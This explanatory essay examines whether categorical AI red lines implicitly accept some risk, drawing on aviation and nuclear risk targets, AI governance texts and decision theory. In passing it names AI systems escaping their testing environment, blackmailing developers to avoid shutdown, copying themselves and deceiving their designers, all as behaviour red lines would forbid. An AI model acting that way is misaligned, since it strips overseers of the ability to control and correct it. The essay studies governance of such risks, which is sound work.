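# Do categorical AI red lines contain a hidden risk tolerance?

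## What red lines and risk tolerances are

An AI red line is a rule that forbids an AI capability, behaviour or use regardless of the costs and benefits in a particular case. A risk tolerance is the highest probability of a harm of stated severity that a decision-maker will accept. Scientists, campaigners and some UN officials want governments to agree on red lines for AI, while regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have long used written risk tolerances. People who study AI risk disagree about whether red lines are a different instrument from risk tolerances or are risk tolerances with an unstated probability.

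Suppose a treaty bans every AI model that scores above 60 on a hypothetical test of how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A company trains a model that scores 59 and lawfully sells it. This model presumably gives almost as much help as one that scores 61, so it carries some chance of catastrophe, which the governments behind the treaty have allowed. According to the implied-tolerance argument, they have therefore accepted that risk. Drawing any red line means accepting the risk just below it, so every red line is an unstated risk tolerance. Defenders of red lines reply that the governments chose 60 because nobody could tell them the probability of catastrophe at either 59 or 61. Another reply is that rival states can agree on a test score and send inspectors to check it, which they could hardly do with a probability.

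### Risk, tolerance and threshold

In this dispute, risk means the probability that a harm of stated severity happens over a stated period or amount of activity. Without those details, a figure like "one in a million" is too vague to act on. A risk tolerance is a chosen maximum, *p\**, for that probability, *p*. The activity may continue only while *p* is at or below *p\**. Some writers call the tolerance a "risk threshold" or "risk limit."

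US airworthiness rules for large aircraft have long required that any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable". The rules don't define this with a number, but the Federal Aviation Administration does in its advisory circular on system design and analysis, which puts it on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. Regulators derived the figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for roughly a tenth of them, or one in ten million flight-hours. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this severity, and divided the allowance equally among them. This gave a limit of one in a billion for each kind of failure, rather than for the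 aircraft as a whole.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in its Safety Assessment Principles, sets two targets for the annual chance that accidents at a nuclear site kill any given person off the site: 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. A new plant should at least meet the first. Once the risk is below the second, inspectors do not normally ask for further reductions, though the operator still has a legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Between the two, an operator who declines a further safety measure has to show that its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. People can also dispute figures like these. Someone who lived for fifty years at the 1 in 10,000 level would run a risk of about 1 in 200, and might reasonably find that too high.

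A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which building or releasing a model is forbidden or requires added safeguards. It describes the model, whereas a tolerance describes the harm, and it takes several steps to get from one to the other. For the invented treaty, the yearly risk that a model adds would be very roughly *n* × *g* × *d*. Here *n* is the number of people who try to make such a weapon in a year, *g* is the chance that one of them gets real help from the model despite its safeguards, and *d* is how much that help raises the chance of success. The test score helps estimate only *d*, and does so imperfectly. Two models with the same score can carry different risks if one company guards its model well and another lets anybody download it.

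A capability threshold is also a red line if crossing it triggers an unconditional prohibition. If the developer may continue after adding safeguards, the rule is conditional. People often call such rules red lines too, which blurs the distinction between conditional and categorical rules.

If experts think the real danger begins at a score of 80 and the treaty stops models at 60, the 20-point gap is the safety margin. The residual risk is the risk that remains when everybody fully obeys the rule. Here it includes any risk from the model that scores 59 and any danger the test missed.

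### What a red line can forbid

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the most prominent campaign for AI red lines, is run by two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society (2025). It defines red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", and divides them into lines on AI behaviours (what systems can do) and lines on AI uses (what people may do with them). A finer division is more helpful here, based on what an inspector would examine: the computation used to train a model, the model's capability, its behaviour, or how people use it.

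Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Existing law uses it to trigger duties, not to set a limit. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer then has extra obligations. Actual bans appear only in proposals, such as the draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU figure. Inspectors can estimate compute before a model exists, from the chips used and how long they run. But compute is only an indirect measure of harm, and the same amount yields a more capable model each year as training methods improve.

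Red lines on capability track the danger more closely. One of the Global Call's examples is a ban on deploying AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction. The principle is clear enough, but to apply it somebody has to decide how much help is too much, since a good chemistry textbook also facilitates such weapons to some small degree. AI developers have had to make such decisions in their own safety policies. Another of the Call's examples, on cyber-attack, would cover the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws at a pace that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". Where that line falls depends on how quickly defenders work, so an unchanged model could cross it if patching slowed down.

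Behaviour is what a system does, as opposed to what it could do. Self-replication is the standard example. A rule on behaviour might forbid an AI system from copying itself onto other computers without human permission. The Global Call would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. This is strictly a ban on a capability, although the organisers list it under behaviours. A system that could copy itself but never has would break the Call's rule and comply with a rule on behaviour. Enforcing the Call's rule requires a test of what systems can do, while enforcing a rule on behaviour requires monitoring, which may reveal a breach only after the copies exist.

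Lines on use restrict people rather than the model. The Call's organisers cite the 2024 agreement between the US and Chinese heads of state that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A military could own a system able to choose targets and recommend a launch and still respect that line, as long as a person decides. Some lines on use are already law. The AI Act, for example, bans a class of applications outright within the EU. Companies also draw such lines. According to the same organisers, the AI developer Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War.

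| What the line forbids | Example | What stays lawful just beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Draft treaty's ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations | A run slightly under 10²⁴, with better methods |
| Capability | Ban on deploying models that facilitate weapons of mass destruction | A model whose help falls just short of the chosen level |
| Behaviour | Ban on copying itself without permission | A model that could copy itself and has not |
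| Use | No nuclear launch without a human decision | A system that advises the human who decides |

The implied-tolerance argument relies on the last column, and it applies differently from row to row. Under the compute and capability rules, the closest lawful alternative is a slightly weaker version of what is forbidden. A launch system that advises a human differs in kind, at least on paper, from one that decides alone, but there would be little difference in practice if a hurried officer approved whatever appeared on the screen.

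### The demand for red lines since 2024

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued a statement naming five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyber-attacks, and the deception of a system's own designers or regulators. The scientists phrased most of these as things no AI system should be "able to" do. They warned of catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes but did not estimate how likely those were.

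Two months later, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This rule is conditional in the sense given above, because a company with adequate safeguards may go ahead. Each company could choose its own thresholds and define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, or other factors.

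The Global Call followed in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's 80th session. Its signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to ensure the lines were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". By the summer of 2026 the organisers counted over 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent individuals in support, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to what they call scientific-diplomatic dialogues.

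Their plan was more modest than their headline. The organisers hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a clearer list. By the end of the year they foresaw either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. A government could follow every step of that plan and still have no enforceable agreement on 31 December. The organisers report that the campaign's first months included six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty. Participants in every workshop arrived at the same six areas of concern, from weapons of mass destruction to children's safety. That is some evidence of agreement on subjects, but it doesn't show where the line in each subject would fall.

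Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took up the demand in September 2026. In *HRC63* (2026), his opening statement to the 63rd session of the Human Rights Council, he said that countries hosting AI and those in its supply chains needed at a minimum "to come together around agreed red lines", with independent verification. He asked for "cast iron guarantees" of safety. He also suggested a rough criterion, that an AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. This criterion treats behaviour as proof of excessive capability, so anyone who applied it would learn that a model was too powerful only after it had misbehaved.

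National leaders have since moved towards common oversight without adopting red lines. Two weeks after Türk's speech, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". On this wording, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting of states. The appeal is not binding and specifies no technical thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

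On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the first ten companies to sign. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the declaration has no shared risk limits, and CeSIA, which helps to run the Global Call, complained that it is too weak. More leaders seem to have joined afterwards, since dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) quotes Macron's later count of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

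The red line on autonomous weapons, the only one on which states have held long formal talks, fared no better that month. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. On 21 November, governments meeting in Geneva gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord, with no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language.

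Two days later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management with independent oversight "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That would put the date at about November 2027, almost a year past the Global Call's deadline, and a risk management framework may or may not include prohibitions. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* (2026) noted that the hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal, not an agreement, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. So the Global Call entered December 2026, its last month, with no reported international agreement of the kind it demands and no sign that one was close.

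None of the four main texts in this history (the Beijing statement, the Seoul commitments, the Global Call and Türk's speech) gives a probability of catastrophe or a maximum acceptable one. The Global Call's website does cite a forecast in which the median expert expected AI systems to become able to replicate and spread on their own in 2027, but this does not address how likely harm would then be or how much harm is acceptable. Türk's "cast iron guarantees", taken literally, would mean zero tolerance for risk, which neither the aviation nor the nuclear regulator demands. The companies at Seoul came closest to the language of tolerance with the word "intolerable", which implies that they would tolerate some lower level of risk, but the commitments do not specify that level.

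## The case that every red line accepts a risk

The founding texts of the red-lines campaign contain no probability of catastrophe. According to the implied-tolerance argument, the people who turn those texts into enforceable rules will settle on one all the same, because they have to decide where each line goes. The argument has four premises:

1. There is some risk just below the line.
2. Risk rises smoothly with capability, with no jump at the line.
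3. Whatever a rule does not forbid, it permits.
4. To permit a known risk is to accept it.

The conclusion is that anyone who draws a red line accepts a risk nearly as large as the smallest risk they forbid.

The hypothetical treaty bans all models that score above 60 on a test of how much they help with biological weapons. The governments could have stopped a model that scores 60 by drawing the line at 50, but they let companies sell it. On this view, they have accepted its risk just as a regulator does by writing down a figure for acceptable risk.

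The governments allow a score of 60 and ban 61, so their risk tolerance lies between the risks at those two scores. If risk rises smoothly, the two risks are almost equal, and an observer can work out the tolerance almost exactly. If risk instead leapt from 1 in 100,000 at 60 to 1 in 100 at 61, any tolerance between those figures would explain the treaty, and an observer could conclude only that the governments accept some risk, perhaps a trivial one. The inference also assumes that the governments chose 60 because of its risk and not, say, because it was the only number their rivals would agree to.

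Descriptions of red lines often conflict with these premises. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* presents red lines and similar thresholds as the point where "specific dangerous scenarios become possible". Taken literally, this means there is no risk below the line. But a trained team with a good laboratory might succeed with a model that would be useless to an amateur, so what is possible depends on who is trying.

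*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of red lines to arms control. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines prohibit some risks as categorically intolerable instead of managing them. A proponent of the implied-tolerance argument can agree that an engineered pandemic would be intolerable. But the invented treaty forbids a model, and a model only makes a pandemic more or less likely, so the drafters have to decide how much a model may raise that likelihood before they forbid it.

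### Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's version

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the strongest version of the argument in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), which is about AI companies rather than treaties. They start from the premise that developers of the most advanced models "necessarily accept some level of risk". A company could avoid all risk only by building nothing. Once it builds something, its managers must have some view of how much risk is too much, even if nobody has written it down.

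Koessler and her co-authors regard capability thresholds as one way of expressing that view. A capability threshold is an indirect criterion of acceptable risk. A direct criterion would set, for example, the maximum number of percentage points by which an AI system may raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly states that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds to set their risk acceptance criteria, which define how much risk is acceptable and on what basis.

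This version of the argument is harder to resist than the bare premises because it doesn't depend on showing that anyone has contradicted themselves. A company can use whatever thresholds it likes, but if it cites danger to explain why they aren't stricter or looser, its explanation will involve some judgement about how much danger is acceptable.

Koessler and her co-authors also identify a practical problem with leaving the judgement unstated. Without a common tolerance, people may set thresholds at different levels of risk in different domains. Red lines have this problem too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that participants at the Seventh Athens Roundtable, an international meeting, judged red lines necessary in seven domains, including cyber-attack, loss of control and the autonomous control of critical infrastructure. Different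 specialists would presumably draft each line.

Suppose the biologists' line leaves a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and the cyber specialists' line leaves a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, for attacks that would kill equally many people. Halving the biological risk would remove 50 chances in 100,000, while eliminating the cyber risk would remove one. Effort spent tightening the cyber line would probably do more good if it went to the biological line instead, but nobody can see this while both lines are expressed only as scores on different tests.

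The remedy could include different tolerances for different types of harm, as long as someone chose the differences deliberately. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024 and scored their agreement from −2 to 2. The experts favoured different risk thresholds for different types of harm (1.22) and opposed having only one threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). A government might have good reasons to tolerate more risk of economic damage than of mass death.

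Koessler and her co-authors give several more arguments for stating a tolerance. It may bring companies' conduct more in line with society's concerns, and it helps ensure that somebody acts on a risk estimate. It also guards against motivated reasoning, because a company that has not said in advance which probability is too high can look at the estimate for its finished model and decide that it is acceptable. A tolerance also doesn't commit a company to particular safety measures, since the company can replace a safeguard with a better one as long as the risk stays under the limit.

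Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they argue that companies without explicit risk tolerances "implicitly define acceptable risk" through the safeguards they choose, and that outsiders struggle to examine the result. A stated tolerance also gives outsiders a fixed reference point for noticing when a company weakens its standards.

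Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' safety policies and found none that set a risk tolerance combining probability with severity. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as death or serious injury to thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. If the implied-tolerance argument is right, an observer could infer that probability from the company's thresholds.

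### From a tolerance to a line

Koessler and her co-authors propose a three-step method. First, somebody sets a risk tolerance, with a probability and a severity. Second, analysts build risk models, which trace the paths from an AI system to the harm. For a biological attack, a path might run from a person with a motive, through an AI system that answers their questions, to a working pathogen and its release. The analysts estimate how likely each stage is and how much the AI system changes that likelihood. Third, they use the risk model to find the capability at which risk would exceed the tolerance, and the safeguards that would bring it back within the tolerance. That capability becomes the threshold, and an AI system that reaches it must have those safeguards.

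A company could instead use the tolerance directly, by estimating the risk of each new model and comparing it with the limit. Koessler and her co-authors do not recommend relying mainly on this for now, because risk is much harder to estimate than capability. A capability test does not measure, for example, how many people will attempt an attack or how well the safeguards will hold. The company would therefore use the tolerance to justify its capability threshold, and base its decisions mainly on that threshold. If risk estimates become more reliable, they would have companies use the tolerance more directly.

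One objection is that an estimate too unreliable to decide whether to release one model also seems too unreliable to set a threshold for all of them. Timing partly answers this. By the time a company estimates the risk of a finished model, it has already paid for the model and wants to sell it. If the company sets a threshold beforehand, outsiders have a chance to check the reasoning, and there is less to argue about on release day.

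However, setting thresholds early doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), and that companies may downplay risks to stay within them (1.44). This is one reason to have someone other than the company choose the tolerance, and Koessler and her co-authors think regulators should ultimately choose it. Setting thresholds early also doesn't correct errors in the risk model, which carry over into the threshold. Defenders of precautionary rules object to the whole method because they doubt that anyone can supply a usable probability at all.

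The survey gives the method only mild support. Experts agreed slightly that risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds (0.56). On a closely related statement, that certain capabilities should count as a threshold because they make unacceptable risk likely, private-sector respondents were neutral (−0.08) and other respondents were fairly favourable (0.70). Experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22). On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed with a strict rule against deploying any system that exceeds one (0.00), and they worried about the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk (1.23). These views are close to what Koessler et al. recommend, but the survey is not wholly independent of that paper, because Schuett led the survey and co-wrote the paper.

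The same experts agreed that there should be red lines (1.01), which the questionnaire defined as unacceptable model capabilities regardless of any safeguards. They supported risk thresholds about as strongly (1.07). So most of them apparently thought that the two were compatible and that neither made the other redundant. Schuett and colleagues warn that respondents may have understood the terms differently, and that asking about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

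More striking support comes from inside the campaign for red lines. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) is executive director of CeSIA and, according to his CV, the initiator of the Global Call. In a research agenda for the campaign, he suggests following Koessler's method of fixing the acceptable risk, then using the best available risk models to define capability thresholds. He wants better risk models partly to show that some AI companies are prepared to take too much risk. He expects companies to choose inadequate thresholds by default, and wants civil society and independent experts to propose better ones.

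Segerie would like existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, to meet at least the aviation standard of about one in a billion per flight-hour. It isn't clear what should replace the flight-hour, but the limit would allow some risk under each of three readings. If it applied to each calendar hour, for all AI systems together, it would allow a yearly risk of about 1 in 114,000. If it applied to each hour that each model runs, the total allowed risk would grow with the number of models. If he meant one in a billion per year, the limit would be almost nine thousand times stricter than under the first reading.

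Segerie also thinks that people can draw a red line too early. OpenAI was initially afraid to release GPT-2, an early language model, and he finds this caution reasonable given what people knew at the time. He now believes that banning models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. Red lines allow no weighing of costs and benefits in individual cases, but Segerie, one of their leading advocates, evidently weighs them when deciding where to draw the lines. He speaks only for himself, since the Global Call has not adopted a risk tolerance, but his agenda makes it hard to treat "red lines" and "risk tolerances" as the slogans of two opposing camps.

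### A line at 60, in numbers

The following example is invented, including the curve. Suppose that a model with capability score *c* adds a yearly risk of catastrophe of

*r*(*c*) = 10^(*c*/20 − 6).

A model that scores 0 adds a risk of one in a million a year. Every 20 points multiply the risk by ten, and every single point raises it by about 12%. There is no jump anywhere. An observer who knows this curve can read a tolerance off any line:

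| Highest score the treaty permits | Implied tolerance per model, per year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 80 | 1 in 100 |

Koessler's method uses the same table from right to left, starting with the tolerated risk and finding the line that matches it. A government that tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 would draw the line at 40. A government that holds a single model to Segerie's standard would draw it at about 19 if the standard is read as allowing 1 in 114,000 a year. If the standard is read as one in a billion per year, no line would be low enough, because even a model that scores 0 is a thousand times too risky. The line also depends on the risk model, so analysts who underestimate the risk tenfold will put the line 20 points too high.

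The tolerance applies to each model separately, because the treaty limits how capable a model may be but not how many models companies may sell. Suppose twenty models sit exactly at the line and their risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them leads to a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Over ten years, if nothing changed, it would be about 18%. A government that found a risk of 1 in 1,000 acceptable for one model might find these combined risks unacceptable.

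The risks of real models would overlap to some extent, because an attacker who succeeds with one model might have succeeded with another. If they overlapped completely, twenty models would be no more dangerous than one. But if the risks were independent, a government that wanted to keep the total risk from twenty models at 1 in 1,000 would have to lower the line from 60 to about 34. Anyone who makes the implied-tolerance argument, or writes a red line with it in mind, therefore has to specify whether the tolerance applies to each model or to the world as a whole.

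Test error changes the figure again. Suppose the test has a standard deviation of 5 points, so that about a third of results miss the true score by more than 5, and suppose that all true scores were equally likely beforehand. A company's model measures 59, just within the treaty's limit. If its true score were 59, its yearly risk would be 0.89 in 1,000. But the true score could easily be 54 or 64, where the risk is 0.50 or 1.58 in 1,000, and those average to 1.04. The average is higher than 0.89 because the risk curve gets steeper as it rises, so a true score 5 points above the measured one adds more risk than a true score 5 points below removes.

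Averaging over the possible true scores multiplies the risk at 59 by *e*^(*s*²/2), where *s* is the test's standard deviation (5 points) times the rate at which the curve rises (ln(10)/20 per point). This factor is about 1.18, so the mean risk is about 1.05 in 1,000. The model is legal, but its mean risk exceeds the tolerance that the line seemed to imply. To keep the mean risk at 1 in 1,000, the treaty would have to set the line at a measured score of about 58.5. If the test's standard deviation were 10 points, a model measured at 59 would carry a mean risk of about 1.7 in 1,000.

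These figures assume that all true scores were equally likely. If inspectors knew that most models were far weaker, a result of 59 would more often overestimate the true score, and the mean risk would be lower. Selective reporting by companies could raise it. A company that ran the test five times and reported only the lowest result could typically get a model with a true score of 65 through at about 59, and that model's risk is nearly 1.8 in 1,000.

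The burden of proof matters as much as the quality of the test. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the international debate on red lines largely places the burden on developers, who would have to show before release that a model lacks a particular dangerous capability. With a noisy test, they can show this only to some degree of confidence. If the treaty required 95% confidence that the true score was no higher than 60, a model would have to measure about 52 or less, and its mean risk at 52 would be a little under 1 in 2,000. Requiring this level of confidence would more than halve the risk the governments accept, even though the line would stay at 60.

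The curve also holds only if all companies guard their models equally well. Suppose 100 people a year try to make such a weapon, one in ten of them gets past the safeguards, and help from a model that scores 60 raises each person's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. Multiplying these gives the yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. Now suppose another company lets anyone download a model with the same score and no working safeguards. All 100 people get its help, and the yearly risk is 1 in 100. A treaty that limits only capability permits both models. Since the implied tolerance is the risk of the most dangerous thing the line permits, the governments have, strictly speaking, accepted 1 in 100.

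The accepted risk can also change after the treaty enters into force. If the number of people who attempt an attack doubles, the risk at every score doubles. The governments would have to lower the line by 6 points to restore the original risk. If they do nothing, their implied tolerance doubles without anyone deciding that it should. The problem also arises outside treaties. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve AI companies a score of 10% or less for monitoring changes of this sort, such as attackers becoming more capable.

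### What a drafter would have to disclose

If the argument succeeds, whoever drafts a red line should tell the public what risk remains when everybody obeys it. For the invented treaty, the governments might explain in a note that they permit models up to a score of 60, and say which catastrophe they mean, for example an attack that kills more than 10,000 people. They would report their estimate that each such model adds a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000 with ordinary safeguards, or 1 in 100 with none. They would add that they expect about twenty models at the line, with a combined risk of around 2% a year, and that test error raises the average risk of a model measured at 60 by almost a fifth. They should also give a range for each estimate and publish the risk model behind it, so that outsiders can find the step they disagree with.

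The drafter would also have to choose a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* observes that many AI organisations now rely on marginal risk, the difference in risk compared with a chosen baseline, and that developers choose different baselines. In the example, the baseline is a world without the model. A company might prefer to compare its model with a world in which rivals already sell similar models, where one more adds very little risk. A treaty that adopted this baseline could admit many models in succession, each with a negligible marginal risk, while the total risk kept rising.

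*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries and finds that government agencies in these fields commonly define acceptable risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm. Someone drafting an AI red line who followed this practice would explain what people gain from models that score between, say, 40 and 60, and why that gain justifies a tenfold increase in risk per model. Once regulators publish such figures, others can compare them. US nuclear regulators, the paper reports, require the risk of damage to a reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the French threshold is ten times stricter. Anyone can therefore ask why the US accepts more risk, but they couldn't make the same comparison between two AI treaties that each set a limit of 60 on a different test.

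Even a complete halt to the development of more advanced AI would require its drafters to say when it should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses basing that decision on a prediction of how likely unrestricted development would be to cause catastrophic harm, such as human extinction, over perhaps 25 years. It also considers ending an agreement once scientists conclude that the risk has fallen sufficiently. Whoever decides what counts as sufficient will set a risk tolerance, even if the original ban contained none.

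The governments could make all these disclosures and still keep the line. Inspectors could still enforce the score of 60 without exceptions, and no company could escape the ban by producing its own favourable estimate of risk. But the governments could not honestly describe every model below 60 as safe. If they had no estimate of the risk at 60, they would have to say so and give whatever other reason they had for choosing it over 50 or 70.

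## The reply that a red line is precaution where no probability is known

An official asked why the invented treaty stops models at 60 might say that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe at that score, and that the ban is a response to not knowing. The implied-tolerance argument treats the line as evidence of a probability that the governments accepted. If the official is right, they had no such probability for an observer to uncover.

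The official is describing deep uncertainty, in which the evidence is not enough to settle on one probability and experts disagree even about which model to use to calculate it. If the estimate were only rough, an engineer could add a margin of error and carry on. Under a precautionary rule, people act against a serious possible harm before they know how probable it is, and defenders of this reply think a red line is such a rule.

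### Roulette, urns and jungles

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the distinction to work out when precaution is reasonable. People face risk when the probabilities are well defined, as at a roulette table, and uncertainty when the probabilities are vague or missing but people still know something relevant about what might happen. The everyday word "risk" covers both.

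Daniel Ellsberg, another economist, showed in 1961 why the difference matters for anyone who infers beliefs from choices. He imagined an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays the same prize:

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | Exactly 1/3 |
| B | Black | Somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
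| C | Red or yellow | Somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | Exactly 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, but no single probability for black fits both choices. If they prefer A to B because they think red is more likely than black, they should also prefer C to D, since yellow wins in both C and D. A better explanation is that they favour bets whose odds they know. Someone who compares bets by their lowest possible chance of winning would choose A (1/3 against 0) and D (2/3 against 1/3). This person assigns black the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 2/3. Such ranges, or sets, are called imprecise probabilities.

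The choice of A over B does not by itself show that the person thought black was unlikely. Defenders of precaution think it is similarly a mistake to infer a risk tolerance from a red line.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accuses professional risk analysts of a related error, which he calls the tuxedo fallacy. They often proceed as if they had reliable probabilities for every outcome, as they might in a casino, but real decisions are usually more like an expedition into an unknown jungle. Hansson wants engineers to keep using probabilistic analysis but supplement it with safety factors and multiple barriers, because otherwise they will attend only to dangers they can quantify.

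Toxicologists set an acceptable dose for people by dividing a dose that was acceptable in animal experiments by a safety factor, usually 100. They can do this without estimating the probability that the smaller dose harms someone. The invented treaty's safety margin, between 60 and 80, works the same way.

Catastrophes caused by AI are closer to risks with unknown probabilities than to risks with known ones. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against records of floods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that these AI catastrophes have not happened, so analysts cannot test their models against outcomes. Small changes in the assumptions can also produce large changes in the estimate. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence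 on who might attempt an attack.

Koessler and colleagues also observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. This fits with the thresholds being precautionary. But a company might also leave out likelihood because estimating it is expensive, or because publishing a figure would be embarrassing. Koessler and colleagues regard the omission as a fault. It can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model and society may strengthen its defences.

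The reply also works only while the probability is unknown. According to *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), people generally hold that the principle does not apply where precise quantitative predictions are possible. If the governments got a reliable estimate of the risk at 60 next year, they could no longer defend the line by saying that nobody knows the risk. They would have to move the line, justify accepting the risk, or give another reason for keeping the line where it is.

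### Maximin and when to use it

Decision theorists have rules for choosing without probabilities. The best known, maximin, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a case in which it performs badly. One option yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option because 6 is better than 5, giving up a possible 15 to avoid losing a single unit. This would be absurd if the second option had a 99% chance of yielding 15.

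The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to special circumstances. He takes his conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin to argue for principles of justice that people would choose without knowing their own place in society. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them, Gardiner's conditions are that:

1. the decision-makers have no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very insecure ones;
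2. they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

His everyday example is a family that insures its house, paying a premium it will hardly miss to avoid a loss it couldn't bear.

For the invented treaty, the first condition plausibly holds today, and an engineered pandemic satisfies the third. The second condition is harder to meet. If models that score 70 would speed up the search for new medicines, patients waiting for those medicines care a great deal about gains above the minimum. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the second condition as a claim that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. A government could take this view of a pandemic and still value the medicines, but it would then have to explain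 why it allows any model that might contribute to a pandemic, including one that scores 59.

Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, doubt that the conditions carry over from Rawls's thought experiment to public policy at all. Rawls could stipulate one decision-maker and two well-defined options, one of them safe. Climate policy involves many governments, unclear options, and measures that are themselves costly or dangerous. They argue that a precautionary principle for catastrophes seems compelling mainly because its users assume that people can avoid the catastrophe cheaply. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty if it drove developers into countries that had not signed.

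The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general version of this complaint. If regulators must act on every possible threat to health or safety, however speculative the evidence, they must forbid a model that might help a terrorist and also forbid banning it, since the ban might delay a vaccine. The principle then gives no guidance. Defenders of precaution answer that precautionary principles normally apply only to severe dangers, and that acting and not acting are seldom equally dangerous. Sunstein accepts a stronger principle if its scope is narrow, such as one that covers only catastrophic harm.

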